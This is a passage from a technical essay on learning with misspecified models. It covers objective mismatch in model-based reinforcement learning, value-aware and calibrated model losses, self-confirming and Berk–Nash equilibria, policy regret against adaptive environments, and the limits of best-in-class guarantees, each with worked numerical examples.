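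Planning adds its own bias because it selects the policies that look best in the model. Suppose 100 plans are each worth 10, and the model's estimates have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will be about 12.5 on average, so the agent expects 12.5 and gets 10. If some plans are much worse than others, the agent may choose a bad one because the model overestimates it. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a model fitted to an expert's flights can badly underestimate the cost of states the expert never visited, which leads the planned policy to head for those states.

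### Better forecasts, worse decisions

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "objective mismatch" for training a model for likelihood and then using it to earn reward. They trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running animal. Models that gave higher likelihood to data from expert runs tended to earn more reward. There was no clear trend between reward and likelihood on data that covered the whole state space.

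They also took one cart model that gave a reward of 176 and searched for small changes that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. Adjusting only the last layer of the network, about 1% of its parameters, cut the reward to 98 and slightly raised the likelihood. This shows that a model can predict well and still lead to poor decisions, but it doesn't show that ordinary training often produces such models.

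A small example shows how ordinary training can. A robot crosses a river once a day and earns $1 for each safe crossing, until it falls in. The north bridge holds with probability 0.99 and the south bridge with probability 0.90. A lamp on the bank, which affects nothing, is on and off on alternate days. The robot has room for one of two models:

| Model | Lamp | Bridges | Log loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
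| A | Predicts it perfectly | Gives both a 0.945 chance of holding | 0.213 |
| B | Always gives "on" probability 0.5 | Correct | 0.191 + 0.693 = 0.884 |

If the data contain equally many crossings of each bridge, maximum likelihood selects Model A by a wide margin, because knowing about the lamp improves the log loss by 0.693 nats a day and knowing which bridge is safer improves it by only 0.022. But Model A gives the robot no reason to prefer either bridge. If the robot always takes the south one, it makes 9 safe crossings on average before it falls, compared with 99 if it uses Model B.

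In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) ran a controlled experiment on the same effect. An agent in a small grid has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Only six of the twelve variables that describe the grid affect this task. The irrelevant ones include the position of a wandering object. Two models had almost the same total prediction error but succeeded 97% and 37% of the time, because they got different variables wrong. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error on the relevant variables.

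The design partly guarantees this result, because the planner used only the relevant variables and scored them with the exact value function. Wang and colleagues also knew which variables were relevant. When they tried to estimate relevance from a learned model, as a real agent would have to, they reported a negative result.

### Scoring a model by the values it predicts

One remedy is to change the loss. In 2017 Farahmand and colleagues proposed value-aware model learning, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes. The agent chooses a set 𝒱 of functions that might be the value function, and scores a model at each state and action by its worst error in expected value:

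max over v in 𝒱 of | Σ_s′ [ P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a) ] · v(s′) |²

It then averages this over the data. Suppose 𝒱 contains only the value function of the robot's best policy, which is $99 while the robot is standing and zero once it has fallen. Model B's loss is zero because that function does not depend on the lamp. Model A's estimate of the chance of surviving each crossing is off by 0.045, so its error is 0.045 × 99 = $4.46 and its loss is about 20.

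The loss depends heavily on the choice of 𝒱. According to *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if 𝒱 contains every function whose slope is at most C, the loss equals C² times the squared Wasserstein distance between the true and predicted distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The loss then depends on the distance the agent assigns between states. If it places "lamp on" far from "lamp off", errors in predicting the lamp again add to the loss. In 2018 Farahmand replaced the worst case over 𝒱 with the agent's current estimate of the value function. This is simpler, but the estimate is usually poor early in training.

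Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe which models are good enough for a given use. Many planning methods repeatedly apply the Bellman operator, which takes a policy π and a guess v at the value function and returns a better guess:

T_π v(s) = E[ r + γ · v(s′) ], with the action drawn from π.

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions produces the same plan with either model. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can fail to select a value-equivalent model even when the class contains one, as the class in the robot example does.

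They also show that the requirement leaves the model less freedom as the number of independent functions grows. With 10 states and 4 actions, a table of transition probabilities has 360 free parameters. If the model must be right for every policy but only for three independent functions, up to 280 remain free. With ten independent functions, only the true model meets the requirement.

Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalence training with maximum likelihood on three small tasks, including cart-pole, using models of restricted size. Value-equivalence training led to better policies, especially with the smallest models, even though the restricted classes might not contain any exactly value-equivalent model.

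The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind researchers published in 2020. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, write its loss in a general form, of which a simple case is

[ V̂(x̂_m) − ( r_m + γ · V_old(x_{m+1}) ) ]².

Here x̂_m is the state the model predicts after m steps, x_{m+1} is the state actually reached one step later, and V_old is an earlier copy of the value estimate V̂. The program adjusts both the model and V̂ to reduce this loss, without having to predict what the screen or board will look like.

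### Models that learn to be too certain

Voelcker and colleagues prove that these losses can select a wrong model when the model makes random predictions, even if the class contains a correct one. They call such losses uncalibrated, in a different sense from calibrated forecasts. The problem comes from replacing the model's expected value with a single random draw.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.75, and a ticket pays $1 if it does. A correct model samples heads 75% of the time, so its sample differs from the real toss with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. This is also its average squared loss if heads is coded as 1 and tails as 0. A model that always predicts heads has a lower loss of 0.25, but an agent that plans with it would pay up to $1 for a ticket worth 75 cents.

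In general, the sampled loss contains an extra term equal to the variance of the model's predicted values. An agent can estimate this variance by sampling repeatedly from its own model, then subtract it from the loss. In the example, the correct model's loss falls from 0.375 to 0.1875, while the loss of the model that always predicts heads stays at 0.25. Voelcker and colleagues prove that the corrected loss no longer has this bias.

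MuZero's loss also trains the value estimate, which causes a further problem. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to a good state worth 1 or a bad state worth 0. Even if the model is perfect, the state it samples is independent of the real next state, so the loss compares the good state's estimated value with 1 half the time and with 0 the other half. The same happens to the bad state's estimate. Both estimates move to 0.5, and a planner can no longer distinguish the two states. Voelcker and colleagues advise using the corrected loss only for the model, and training the value estimate on real transitions or with another standard method.

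None of this affects models that predict a single next state, which most systems of this kind use. Under continuity conditions, such a model can be sufficient even in a random world, because some state has a value equal to the average value of the possible next states. The model can predict that state, although it may never occur.

On small random problems, the corrected loss gave the most accurate value estimates except when the environment was nearly deterministic. On seven difficult tasks with simulated humanoid and dog bodies, how much the bias mattered depended on the task. Correcting it clearly helped MuZero-style training on the humanoid but made little difference on the dog. A deterministic model did best on the humanoid, but stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog, even though the simulator is deterministic.

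### Collecting data where the policy goes

Ross and Bagnell keep the ordinary log loss and change the data. Their starting point is a bound for an agent that collects data once, fits a model and plans. How much worse its policy can be than another policy π′ depends on how often each of the two visits states and actions that are rare in the data. The agent can choose data that suit a particular π′, but it does not know in advance where its own planned policy will go. Their method, an extension of an algorithm called DAgger (for dataset aggregation), removes this second dependence:

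1. Start with any model in the class and plan a policy in it.
2. Collect new transitions. Take half of them from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's flights, and half from running the current policy in the real world.
3. Add them to all the earlier data and fit the model again. Any online learning algorithm whose average regret tends to zero will do.
4. Plan a new policy in the new model, and return to step 2.

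If the planner finds a policy that looks good in a badly modelled region, part of the next batch of data comes from that region. The half of the batch that comes from exploration is also needed, because without it data from the agent's own policies could outweigh the rest. The agent might then settle on a poor policy because its model no longer describes any better policy.

Let J be a policy's expected total discounted cost, and let π̄ be the policy that picks one of the planned policies at random and follows it. For every policy π′,

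J(π̄) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + c(π′) · H · (ε_model + ε_regret), with H = γC/(1 − γ)².

C is the range of possible costs, and ε_plan measures how far the planner falls short of π′ in the models. The number c(π′) is the largest ratio of how often π′ takes an action in a state to how often that state-action pair appears in the exploration data. The average regret ε_regret tends to zero, which leaves ε_model, the average error of the best single model in the class on all the data collected.

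This guarantee is agnostic in that, as Ross and Bagnell put it, either the method finds a good policy or no model in the class fits the collected data well. It avoids the general hardness of agnostic reinforcement learning by assuming that the agent can plan well and has good exploration data.

However, the factor H from the simulation lemma makes the guarantee weak over long horizons. With γ = 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1, H is 9,900. Even with ideal exploration data, an ε_model of 0.001 allows an extra cost of 9.9 out of a possible 100, and an ε_model of 0.01 allows 99. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the best model in the class is nearly right on the states that matter.

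The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. Ross and Bagnell used the method with linear models to fly a simulated helicopter that had 21 state variables. In one test, the controls took effect after a delay that no model in the class could represent. For every exploration distribution they tried, the method did better than collecting all the data in advance. In the hovering task, it eventually beat a controller derived by linearizing the simulator's own equations around the hovering position, because the learned model was more accurate in the states that the noise and delay produced.

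Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, go further and treat training as a game. One player chooses a model P̂, the other chooses the policy whose value the model misjudges most, and the first player tries to minimize

max over π of | V_π(P) − V_π(P̂) |.

One method finds policies that reveal the model's errors by training an agent in the real environment, with the model's error at each step as its reward. In a simple continuous control task, this reduced prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in the model performed nearly as well in the real environment as the best possible policy.

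Dann and colleagues argue that the game is especially useful when no model in the class is true. In their example, a television in the background shows static. A model trained by likelihood may use its capacity to model the static, which is irrelevant to the game. But their practical algorithm replaces the opposing policy with a critic trained to detect any difference between real and simulated transitions, and a sufficiently flexible critic would detect that the static was missing. They acknowledge that this version loses the focus on policies.

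### Large learned world models

Researchers now train large neural networks, often called world models, to predict video or the results of a software agent's actions. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that scoring them by image quality repeats the objective mismatch. It proposes that evaluators first state which policies, values and outcomes a model has to get right.

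Work on language-model agents supports the same approach. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the agent state what it needs to know before it acts, then build training targets from past transitions relevant to those needs. They report that the agent learns more effectively this way than by predicting the full next observation. *Model What Matters* (2026) also trains the agent to predict only selected parts of each observation, and gives some of these more weight.

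This is still weak evidence about large models in general. Cai and colleagues tested their own method, and the position paper is about how to evaluate models and doesn't settle which training method works best. The cleanest comparisons between value-based and likelihood training come from small problems, where researchers can compute the true values.

### When the task changes

The main objection to fitting a model to decisions is that the decisions may change. If the robot is later rewarded for predicting the lamp, Model B is useless and Model A is perfect. Wang and colleagues found such reversals in their grid, where a variable that was irrelevant to one task determined the correct goal in another. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) similarly notes that a mismatch between model and policy is often acceptable for a single task but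 becomes critical when the environment changes.

The two-coin example shows that the best hypothesis for one decision can be the wrong one for another, even when the coin is the same. Suppose the coin is fair and a ticket that pays $1 on heads costs 30 cents. The two hypotheses are tied in log loss, and also in value-aware loss, because each misjudges the ticket's value by 25 cents. But a learner that uses the 0.75 hypothesis buys the ticket and gains 20 cents on average, while one that uses the 0.25 hypothesis declines. Choosing the hypothesis by the reward it earns therefore breaks the tie in favour of 0.75. If the price rises to 60 cents, a learner that uses the 0.75 hypothesis still buys the ticket but loses 10 cents on average, so 0.25 becomes the better choice.

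Likelihood training does not depend on the task in this way, and if the class contains the truth, training on enough suitable data will find a model that serves every task. Grimm and colleagues prove that if the class does not contain the truth, no model in it is value equivalent for all policies and all functions, so a small agent has to accept errors somewhere. Maximum likelihood puts them where they add the least log loss, which is arbitrary with respect to any later task. In the robot example, it gives up accuracy about the bridges to predict the lamp, although most later tasks would probably depend more on the bridges.

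A stronger argument for prediction is that it gives the model something to learn from before the agent has useful value estimates. When rewards are rare, early value estimates contain almost no information, so a model trained only on them learns little. Many successors of MuZero therefore add a second loss that trains the model to predict the agent's internal representation of the next state. Voelcker and colleagues needed this loss to get more than trivial performance on the humanoid tasks.

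A single loss can also combine the two aims. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) suggests multiplying the prediction error at each step by how steeply the estimated value changes there. An agent that expects new tasks could keep some weight on errors that matter little for the current task, but its model would then be less accurate on that task. It could also store its old transitions and refit the model when the task changes, but a small agent may already have discarded the transitions it needs for the new task.

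## When the learner's actions shape its evidence

A learner has data only on the actions it took, so what it can learn depends on how it has behaved. The guarantees for Bayes' rule, regret and calibration concern the outcomes that occurred. They still hold when the learner's choices help produce those outcomes, but they don't cover what other choices would have produced, which the learner needs to know when choosing an action.

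### The closest hypothesis depends on behaviour

Suppose the two-coin learner bets on every toss, and someone rigs the coin to favour its bets. Heads has probability 0.75 when the learner bets on heads and 0.25 when it bets on tails, but the learner believes that its bets have no effect. If it always bets on heads, the 0.75 hypothesis is exactly right and the 0.25 hypothesis is 0.549 nats per toss from the truth. The reverse holds if it always bets on tails. If it splits its bets evenly, half the tosses land heads and the two hypotheses fit equally well.

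In general, let σ(x) be the share of rounds in which the learner takes action x. Let Q(·|x) be the true distribution of outcomes after x, and Q_h(·|x) the distribution under hypothesis h. The divergence that matters is then

K(σ, h) = Σ_x σ(x) · D( Q(·|x) ‖ Q_h(·|x) ).

*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) proves that, under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on hypotheses that nearly minimize K given the frequencies of the learner's past actions. This holds even if those frequencies never converge.

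If behaviour does settle, actions and beliefs have to support each other. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a strategy σ as a Berk–Nash equilibrium if some belief over the hypotheses meets two conditions:

1. Every action that σ uses has the highest expected payoff under the belief.
2. The belief puts all its weight on hypotheses that minimize K(σ, h).

With several players, each player's strategy must meet both conditions given what the others do. Esponda and Pouzo prove that, under mild assumptions about the hypotheses, every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has such an equilibrium. They also prove that if the players' behaviour converges, it converges to an equilibrium of this kind.

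In the rigged coin game, always betting on heads and always betting on tails are both equilibria. Suppose a winning bet on heads pays $1 and a winning bet on tails pays $2. A learner that believes the 0.75 hypothesis expects 75 cents from heads and 50 cents from tails, so it keeps betting on heads. If it switched to tails, it would earn $1.50 on average.

### A price that confirms a wrong model

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses a case where the same thing can happen to a seller who misjudges how strongly customers respond to price. Suppose average daily sales at price p are 30 − 2p, with normal noise of variance 1, and the seller has no costs. The seller is certain that raising the price by a dollar loses only one sale a day, so every hypothesis for average daily sales has the form a − p, where only a is unknown.

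At price p, the closest hypothesis is a = 30 − p. Given a, the best price under the seller's model is a/2. Both conditions hold only at a price of $10 and a = 20. The seller then sells 10 units a day on average, as the model predicts, and earns $100. The true best price is $7.50, which would sell 15 units and earn $112.50. The seller therefore earns $12.50 a day less than it could, indefinitely, and no amount of sales data at $10 can reveal the error.

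A seller who starts at $7.50 infers that a is 22.5, raises the price to $11.25, and gradually settles at $10. The early sales don't fit the assumed slope, and a plot of sales against price might show the mismatch. But Bayes' rule cannot correct the slope, because every hypothesis has the same one.

Treating the slope as unknown does not help if the price stays at $10, since many combinations of slope and intercept fit sales at a single price. The seller has to try another price. At $9 the model predicts 11 sales a day, and the true average is 12. After 16 days, average daily sales have a standard deviation of 0.25, so the difference would be clear. The trial would actually raise earnings to $108 a day, but the seller expects it to cost $1 a day, so a seller who is certain of the slope has no reason to run it.

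*Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) gives a related example of a seller who wrongly believes that today's price does not affect later demand. If the seller never charges one of two possible prices, it observes no sales at that price, so its data are consistent with any belief about what those sales would be.

A learner can keep a wrong belief even when its hypothesis class contains the truth. Suppose one action always pays 50 cents and another pays $1 with probability either 0.25 or 0.75. A learner that gives the lower probability a weight of 0.6 expects 45 cents from the uncertain action. If it cares only about the current round, it never tries that action and never changes its mind, even if the true probability is 0.75. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, because the learner's beliefs are correct about everything it observes.

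### Behaviour that never settles

In some problems, the beliefs that best fit the data from each action make another action optimal. Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, gave an early example with a seller. According to *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), this is why the seller's behaviour cycles.

Esponda and Pouzo give a numerical case of the same kind. A seller can charge $2 or $10, and average sales are 34 at $2 and 2 at $10. The seller assumes that sales fall linearly with price, with an intercept between 33 and 40 and a slope between 3 and 3.5. The line through the true averages has intercept 42 and slope 4, so it is not in the class. After a long time at $2, the closest line in the class is 40 − 3p, which predicts 10 sales at $10. That would earn $100 rather than $68, so the seller switches, but earns only $20. After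 a long time at $10, all the closest lines predict higher revenue at $2 again.

In the only Berk–Nash equilibrium, the seller mixes between the two prices, charging $2 in 35 periods out of 36. The belief that supports this equilibrium predicts revenue of $66.67 at either price. That belief is wrong about average sales at both prices, so the equilibrium does not confirm the model. Checking average sales at each price separately could detect the error.

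Whether behaviour settles also depends on the hypothesis class and the decision rule. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove convergence for some problems with continuous states and actions in which a single number summarizes the beliefs. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* shows that a seller who misjudges the slope of demand can cycle forever when the hypothesis class is discrete and the seller uses Thompson sampling. Suppose true demand is 30 − 2p, but the seller believes it is a − p, where a is either 18 or 22. The best prices under these two hypotheses are $9 and $11. Sales at $9 favour a = 22, and sales at $11 favour a = 18, so the price keeps changing.

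Even then, the frequencies of the actions may converge. Esponda and colleagues give an example that amounts to rigging the coin so that each bet wins with probability 0.25. A learner that considers every possible bias, but thinks its bets have no effect, ends up betting on heads and tails equally often. It comes to believe that the coin is fair and expects to win half its bets, but it wins only a quarter. The two-coin learner also keeps switching, and the numbers of heads and tails differ by at most one about 78% of the time. In another of their examples, with three actions, even the frequencies cycle forever.

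### Learning that makes things worse

More evidence can also move a learner away from a belief that was correct at the start. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies someone who overestimates their own ability while learning about something else that affects the results. In one example, a team member blames disappointing results on teammates and takes more control, which lowers the team's output further.

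In one version of their model, average output is

a + φ − L(e − φ),

where a is the manager's ability, φ is the teammates' ability, and e is how much freedom the manager gives them. The best choice is e = φ, and L is the loss from a mismatch. Suppose a and φ are both 0, but the manager is certain that a is 1. Let the loss be about 0.8 times the size of the mismatch.

If the manager has to keep e at 0, average output is 0 and the manager explains the disappointment by lowering the estimate of φ to −0.56. This belief is wrong but does not affect output. A manager who can change e responds by giving the team less freedom, which lowers output and seems to confirm that the team is weak. If the manager waits long enough between changes to learn the new average, the estimate falls from −0.56 to −1.05, then to −1.49, and eventually approaches −5. At −5, the manager expects an output of 1 − 5 = −4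 and gets −0.8 × 5 = −4. The manager now predicts average output correctly and so has no reason to revise the estimate.

A larger penalty for mistakes makes the outcome worse, and with a loss of 0.9 per unit instead of 0.8, the estimate approaches −10. An underconfident manager, who is certain that a is −1, does much better. Good results first raise the estimate of φ, but acting on that estimate lowers output, which corrects part of the error. The estimate settles at 0.56, and the manager loses only 0.44 per period.

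The damage depends on the manager's ability a and the teammates' ability φ affecting output in different ways. If output depends only on the action and the team's total ability, an overconfident manager underestimates the teammates by just enough to get the total right, and then acts optimally.

Two laboratory studies support the theory. Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, found that overconfident participants repeatedly chose poor actions, misread the results and formed increasingly mistaken beliefs. In *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* (2020), overconfident participants put in less effort as they learned, and their beliefs about how accurately their work was marked became worse. These experiments show that the mechanism can occur, but not how often it occurs outside the laboratory.

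### Regret when the environment reacts

A learner can avoid models and rely on regret bounds instead, but ordinary regret doesn't account for how the environment would have reacted to other actions.

Suppose a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma for 10,000 rounds against tit-for-tat. In each round, both players score 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. A learner that always defects scores 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 10,004 in total. Its ordinary regret is zero, because defecting is the better reply to each move the opponent actually made. But if it had always cooperated, it would have scored 30,000.

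Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that an algorithm can even achieve low regret by provoking an environment into making every action equally bad. They propose a different comparison. Let f_t(x₁, …, x_t) be the loss in round t after actions x₁ to x_t, and let X₁, X₂, … be the learner's actions. The two kinds of regret against the best constant action are:

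ordinary regret = E[ Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t) ] − min over y of E[ Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y) ]

policy regret = E[ Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t) ] − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y)

Policy regret compares the learner's reward with the reward it would have received if it had played y from the beginning. Against tit-for-tat, always defecting has a policy regret of 19,996 units of reward. Policy regret and ordinary regret are the same when the environment does not react to the learner's actions. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) argues that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an opponent that adapts.

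Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive opponent. In their construction, the opponent chooses an action that the learner takes in the first round with positive probability p. If the learner takes it, every later loss is 1; otherwise every later loss is 0. Over T rounds, the learner's expected loss is about pT, while always taking a different action would have incurred no loss. With two actions, one of them has p of at least one half, so the policy regret can be at least about T/2. Ordinary regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in each round.

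The guarantee returns if the opponent has bounded memory, meaning that each loss depends only on the current action and the previous m. The learner then divides the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. It repeats one action throughout each block and gives the average loss to an ordinary bandit algorithm as if the block were a single round. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent reacts as it would if the learner had always played that action. If the bandit algorithm has regret R(J) after J rounds, the policy regret is at most

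τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

For an algorithm whose ordinary regret grows like √T, the best block length gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). With two actions, m = 1 and a million rounds, the best block length for a standard algorithm is about 47 rounds. The bound on policy regret is then about 43,000, compared with 3,100 for ordinary regret. Against tit-for-tat, blocks of this length clearly show that cooperation earns more reward.

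### Traps and the cost of exploration

The impossibility proof uses a trap, a situation that the learner can enter but not leave. Traps are a problem even when the hypothesis class contains the truth. Suppose a learner knows that one of two doors leads to a loss of 1 in every later round, but not which one. It can use Bayes' rule to identify the bad door once it has gone through, but by then it cannot leave. If the learner cannot get information about the doors beforehand, no strategy guarantees a better than even chance of avoiding the bad one.

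Guarantees about long-run reward therefore require assuming that the effects of mistakes fade. According to Arora and colleagues, Ryabko and Hutter showed in 2008 that a learner can eventually do well in environments that allow rapid recovery from mistakes. Assuming that the environment has bounded memory serves the same purpose.

If traps are possible, exploration can lose far more reward than a few poor rounds would. Suppose a learner earns 0.5 per round and has 10,000 rounds left. An untried action would raise this to 0.6, unless it is a trap that ends all reward. Trying it either gains 1,000 or loses 5,000, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of a trap is below one sixth. The learner needs indirect evidence to estimate that probability, because the direct test is to take the action. A learner that never tries the action may keep a self-confirming belief.

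### Competing with a class of policies

In agnostic reinforcement learning, the learner tries to find a policy nearly as good as the best one in a given class, without assuming that the class contains the optimal policy or that any model is true. The learner usually acts in episodes and starts afresh after each one, so no action can trap it permanently. The problem is still much harder than agnostic prediction because the learner sees the results of only one sequence of actions in each episode.

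For example, a maze might have 30 forks in a row, with two choices at each fork and a prize at one of about a billion exits. If the class has one policy for each route, the natural logarithm of its size is only about 21. But each failure rules out just one route, so the learner needs about half a billion episodes on average.

More structure can make the problem manageable. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank MDPs and Rich Observations* (2021) assumes that each transition probability is a sum of d products, where d is the rank of the environment. In each product, one factor depends on the state and action and the other on the next state. The paper's algorithms have guarantees that depend only logarithmically on the number of policies and polynomially on the number of actions and the length of an episode. But the dependence on d is exponential, and nearly matching lower bounds show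 that this is unavoidable. These results don't help with the maze, because its rank is very high.

Jia and colleagues (2023) studied which policy classes are learnable without such assumptions about the environment. Their measure, the spanning capacity, is roughly the largest number of state–action pairs that policies in the class can reach at one step of a deterministic environment. If the learner can sample transitions from any state, a bounded spanning capacity is enough to make the class learnable. If it has to reach states by acting, some classes with bounded capacity still require more than polynomially many episodes. Being able to return to any state can therefore reduce the data a learner needs, but an agent inside its world usually can't do this.

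Kosoy and Pathak write that agnostic reinforcement learning is usually statistically intractable, and that good bounds are known only for very simple problems.

### Environments that respond to the policy

The environments discussed so far react only to actions the learner has already taken. An environment may also react to the learner's policy, including what the learner would do in situations that have not occurred. Aryal and colleagues give the example of human drivers who anticipate how an autonomous car will behave.

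The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box. Suppose the predictor knows the probability p that the agent's policy takes only the opaque box, but not the agent's individual random choices, and fills the box with probability p. Taking only the opaque box then earns p × $1 million on average, and taking both earns $1,000 more. A learner that compares the average rewards of the two actions will increasingly take both boxes, until p is near zero and it earns about $1,000, whereas a policy that always takes only the opaque box would earn $1 million.

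As Aryal and colleagues report, Bell and colleagues proved in 2021 that reinforcement learners that estimate action values can converge only to ratifiable policies in such environments. A policy is ratifiable if, once the environment has responded to it, no other action looks better than the ones it takes. The optimal policy in this version of Newcomb's problem is not ratifiable. Bell and colleagues also found that these learners may fail to converge to an optimal policy.

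A learner could instead keep each policy for a block of rounds and compare total earnings. This works in the example if the predictor responds to the policy in the current block. But a predictor that foresees the learner's whole program could also respond to the planned switches, in which case the blocks would not show how it treats an agent that never switches.

### What each approach still needs

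A constant learning rate below 1 does not change which hypotheses minimize K, so tempering leaves the seller's price of $10 an equilibrium. Stacking does not help there either, because one hypothesis already forecasts sales at that price perfectly. The main approaches keep some of their guarantees when the learner acts, but good actions require more:

| Approach | What still holds | What good actions also require |
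|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | Total log loss on observed outcomes stays close to that of any hypothesis with substantial prior weight | A true hypothesis, enough exploration and no traps |
| Stacking | Good average forecasts while behaviour stays the same | Data on the actions under consideration |
| Checks and larger classes | The learner can find errors that show up under the actions it takes | Varied actions |
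| Ordinary regret bounds | Low regret in the rounds that occurred | An environment with bounded memory, and blocks of repeated actions |
| Calibration and distinguishers | Forecasts can pass the chosen tests even if outcomes depend on past forecasts | Tests that record the action, and data on each action |
| Partial hypotheses | The learner can approach the best per-round guarantee of a true hypothesis, in the robust bandits where learning is possible | Hypotheses about how the environment reacts |
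| Models fitted to decisions | Accurate values for the policies used in training | Exploration data that cover better policies |

Against tit-for-tat, the partial hypothesis that the opponent may do anything in any round is true, but it guarantees only a payoff of 1 per round, from defecting. A learner that always defects meets that guarantee but misses the payoff of 3 per round from cooperation.

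The best approach depends on facts about the environment that passive data may not reveal. Running different policies from the same starting point and comparing their total rewards would be the most useful test, because it estimates policy regret directly. Changing an action and then changing it back would show how long its effects last. If they fade within a few rounds, the block method is a strong choice. If experiments are safe and a modest extension of the class removes the errors, as when the seller learns the slope, a Bayesian learner that explores should do better because it can generalize from one price to another. Neither experiment is safe where traps are possible, unless the agent can run it in a simulator or on something expendable.

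## Whether doing as well as the best hypothesis is enough

Most theorems that hold without a true hypothesis guarantee that the learner will do about as well as the best member of some class. One can accept these theorems and still think that standard is too low. A stricter standard would require the learner's beliefs to come to match the world, including the parts that are never scored.

### A standard that a learner can meet

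A learner can meet the best-in-class standard without any assumption about the world, at least when its list of hypotheses is finite. A small agent can't follow the advice to find the truth when none of the hypotheses it can hold is true. The best-in-class standard also applies to anything the learner can express as a loss. For example, the loss can be measured in dollars instead of nats, and a rare disaster can be given a large loss.

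A reader commenting on *Embedded World-Models* doubts that an agent can do as well as the best hypothesis in the cases theorists care about most. Solomonoff's rule competes with every computable predictor but is not computable, and no polynomial-time trader can exploit the logical inductor, but the inductor may itself take longer than polynomial time. Any agent that someone can build is a practical strategy, but a rule that searches through all practical strategies is usually not practical itself. Another reader answers that chess programs can't search the whole game tree either, yet they play well by searching a few moves ahead and estimating the rest. The first reader replies that many methods approach the same ideal, and the ideal can't be used to tell which of them work well with limited computation.

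The objection seems right for very large classes. It does not apply to small ones, where the learner has only a few weights to update, but matching the best of a few hypotheses is a modest achievement.

### A gambler with bounded regret

At even odds, a gambler who thinks heads has probability p, above one half, maximizes her expected log wealth by staking a share 2p − 1 of her wealth on heads. A Bayesian with the two-coin class, once she is nearly certain of the 0.75 hypothesis, therefore stakes half of what she has. A head multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and a tail multiplies it by 0.5. On a fair coin, her log wealth changes on average by

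½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.5 = −0.144 per toss.

The result is the same if she favours tails. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, a fortune of $1 million has shrunk to about 57 cents.

Her regret stays bounded throughout. If she sets her stakes by her predictive distribution from the first toss, her wealth always equals the combined wealth of two gamblers who each start with half of her money, one always betting as if the first coin were the true one and the other as if the second were. She therefore always has at least half of what she would have had by betting on the better coin's probabilities from the start. But if the true coin is fair, both gamblers lose nearly all their money, and so does she.

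A defender of the standard can reply that the bettor chose her comparators badly, since she could also have declined to bet. If she sets aside a third of her money and never bets it, she keeps at least that third however the coin lands, and she doesn't need to know that the coin is fair. This is a good reply, but it depends on having an option whose result is known in advance. A farmer who has to plant one of two bad crops has no such option, and even with low regret relative to those crops, he can still have a poor harvest.

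### Errors that good forecasts hide

Two of the failures that Demski and Garrabrant list, oscillation and miscalibration, are visible in the forecasts. The case for truth-tracking rests more on the other three, which can persist even when the forecasts are excellent.

The best hypothesis in a class can forecast almost as well as the truth and still give a bad estimate of a statistic, such as an average cost. Suppose a policy costs an insurer $1 million in one year out of 1,000 and nothing in the others, so it costs $1,000 a year on average. The best hypothesis in the insurer's class puts the chance of a claim at one in 10,000. Its expected log loss is only 0.0014 nats a year higher than that of the true probability, but it implies an average cost of $100. An insurer that relies on it and charges $200 a year loses an average of $800 a year per policy. If the claim were $1 billion, the log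 loss would be the same, but the error in the average cost would be a thousand times larger. Someone who thinks matching the best hypothesis is enough can still answer this example by scoring profits instead of forecasts.

Doing as well as the best hypothesis is not enough for inferring some latent variables. Suppose a bathroom scale reads 2 kg too high, and every hypothesis in a learner's class assumes that the scale is accurate. If someone weighs 70 kg, the learner concludes that they weigh 72 kg and forecasts the readings perfectly. It has no regret even against the true hypothesis, and no loss that depends only on the readings can reveal the error.

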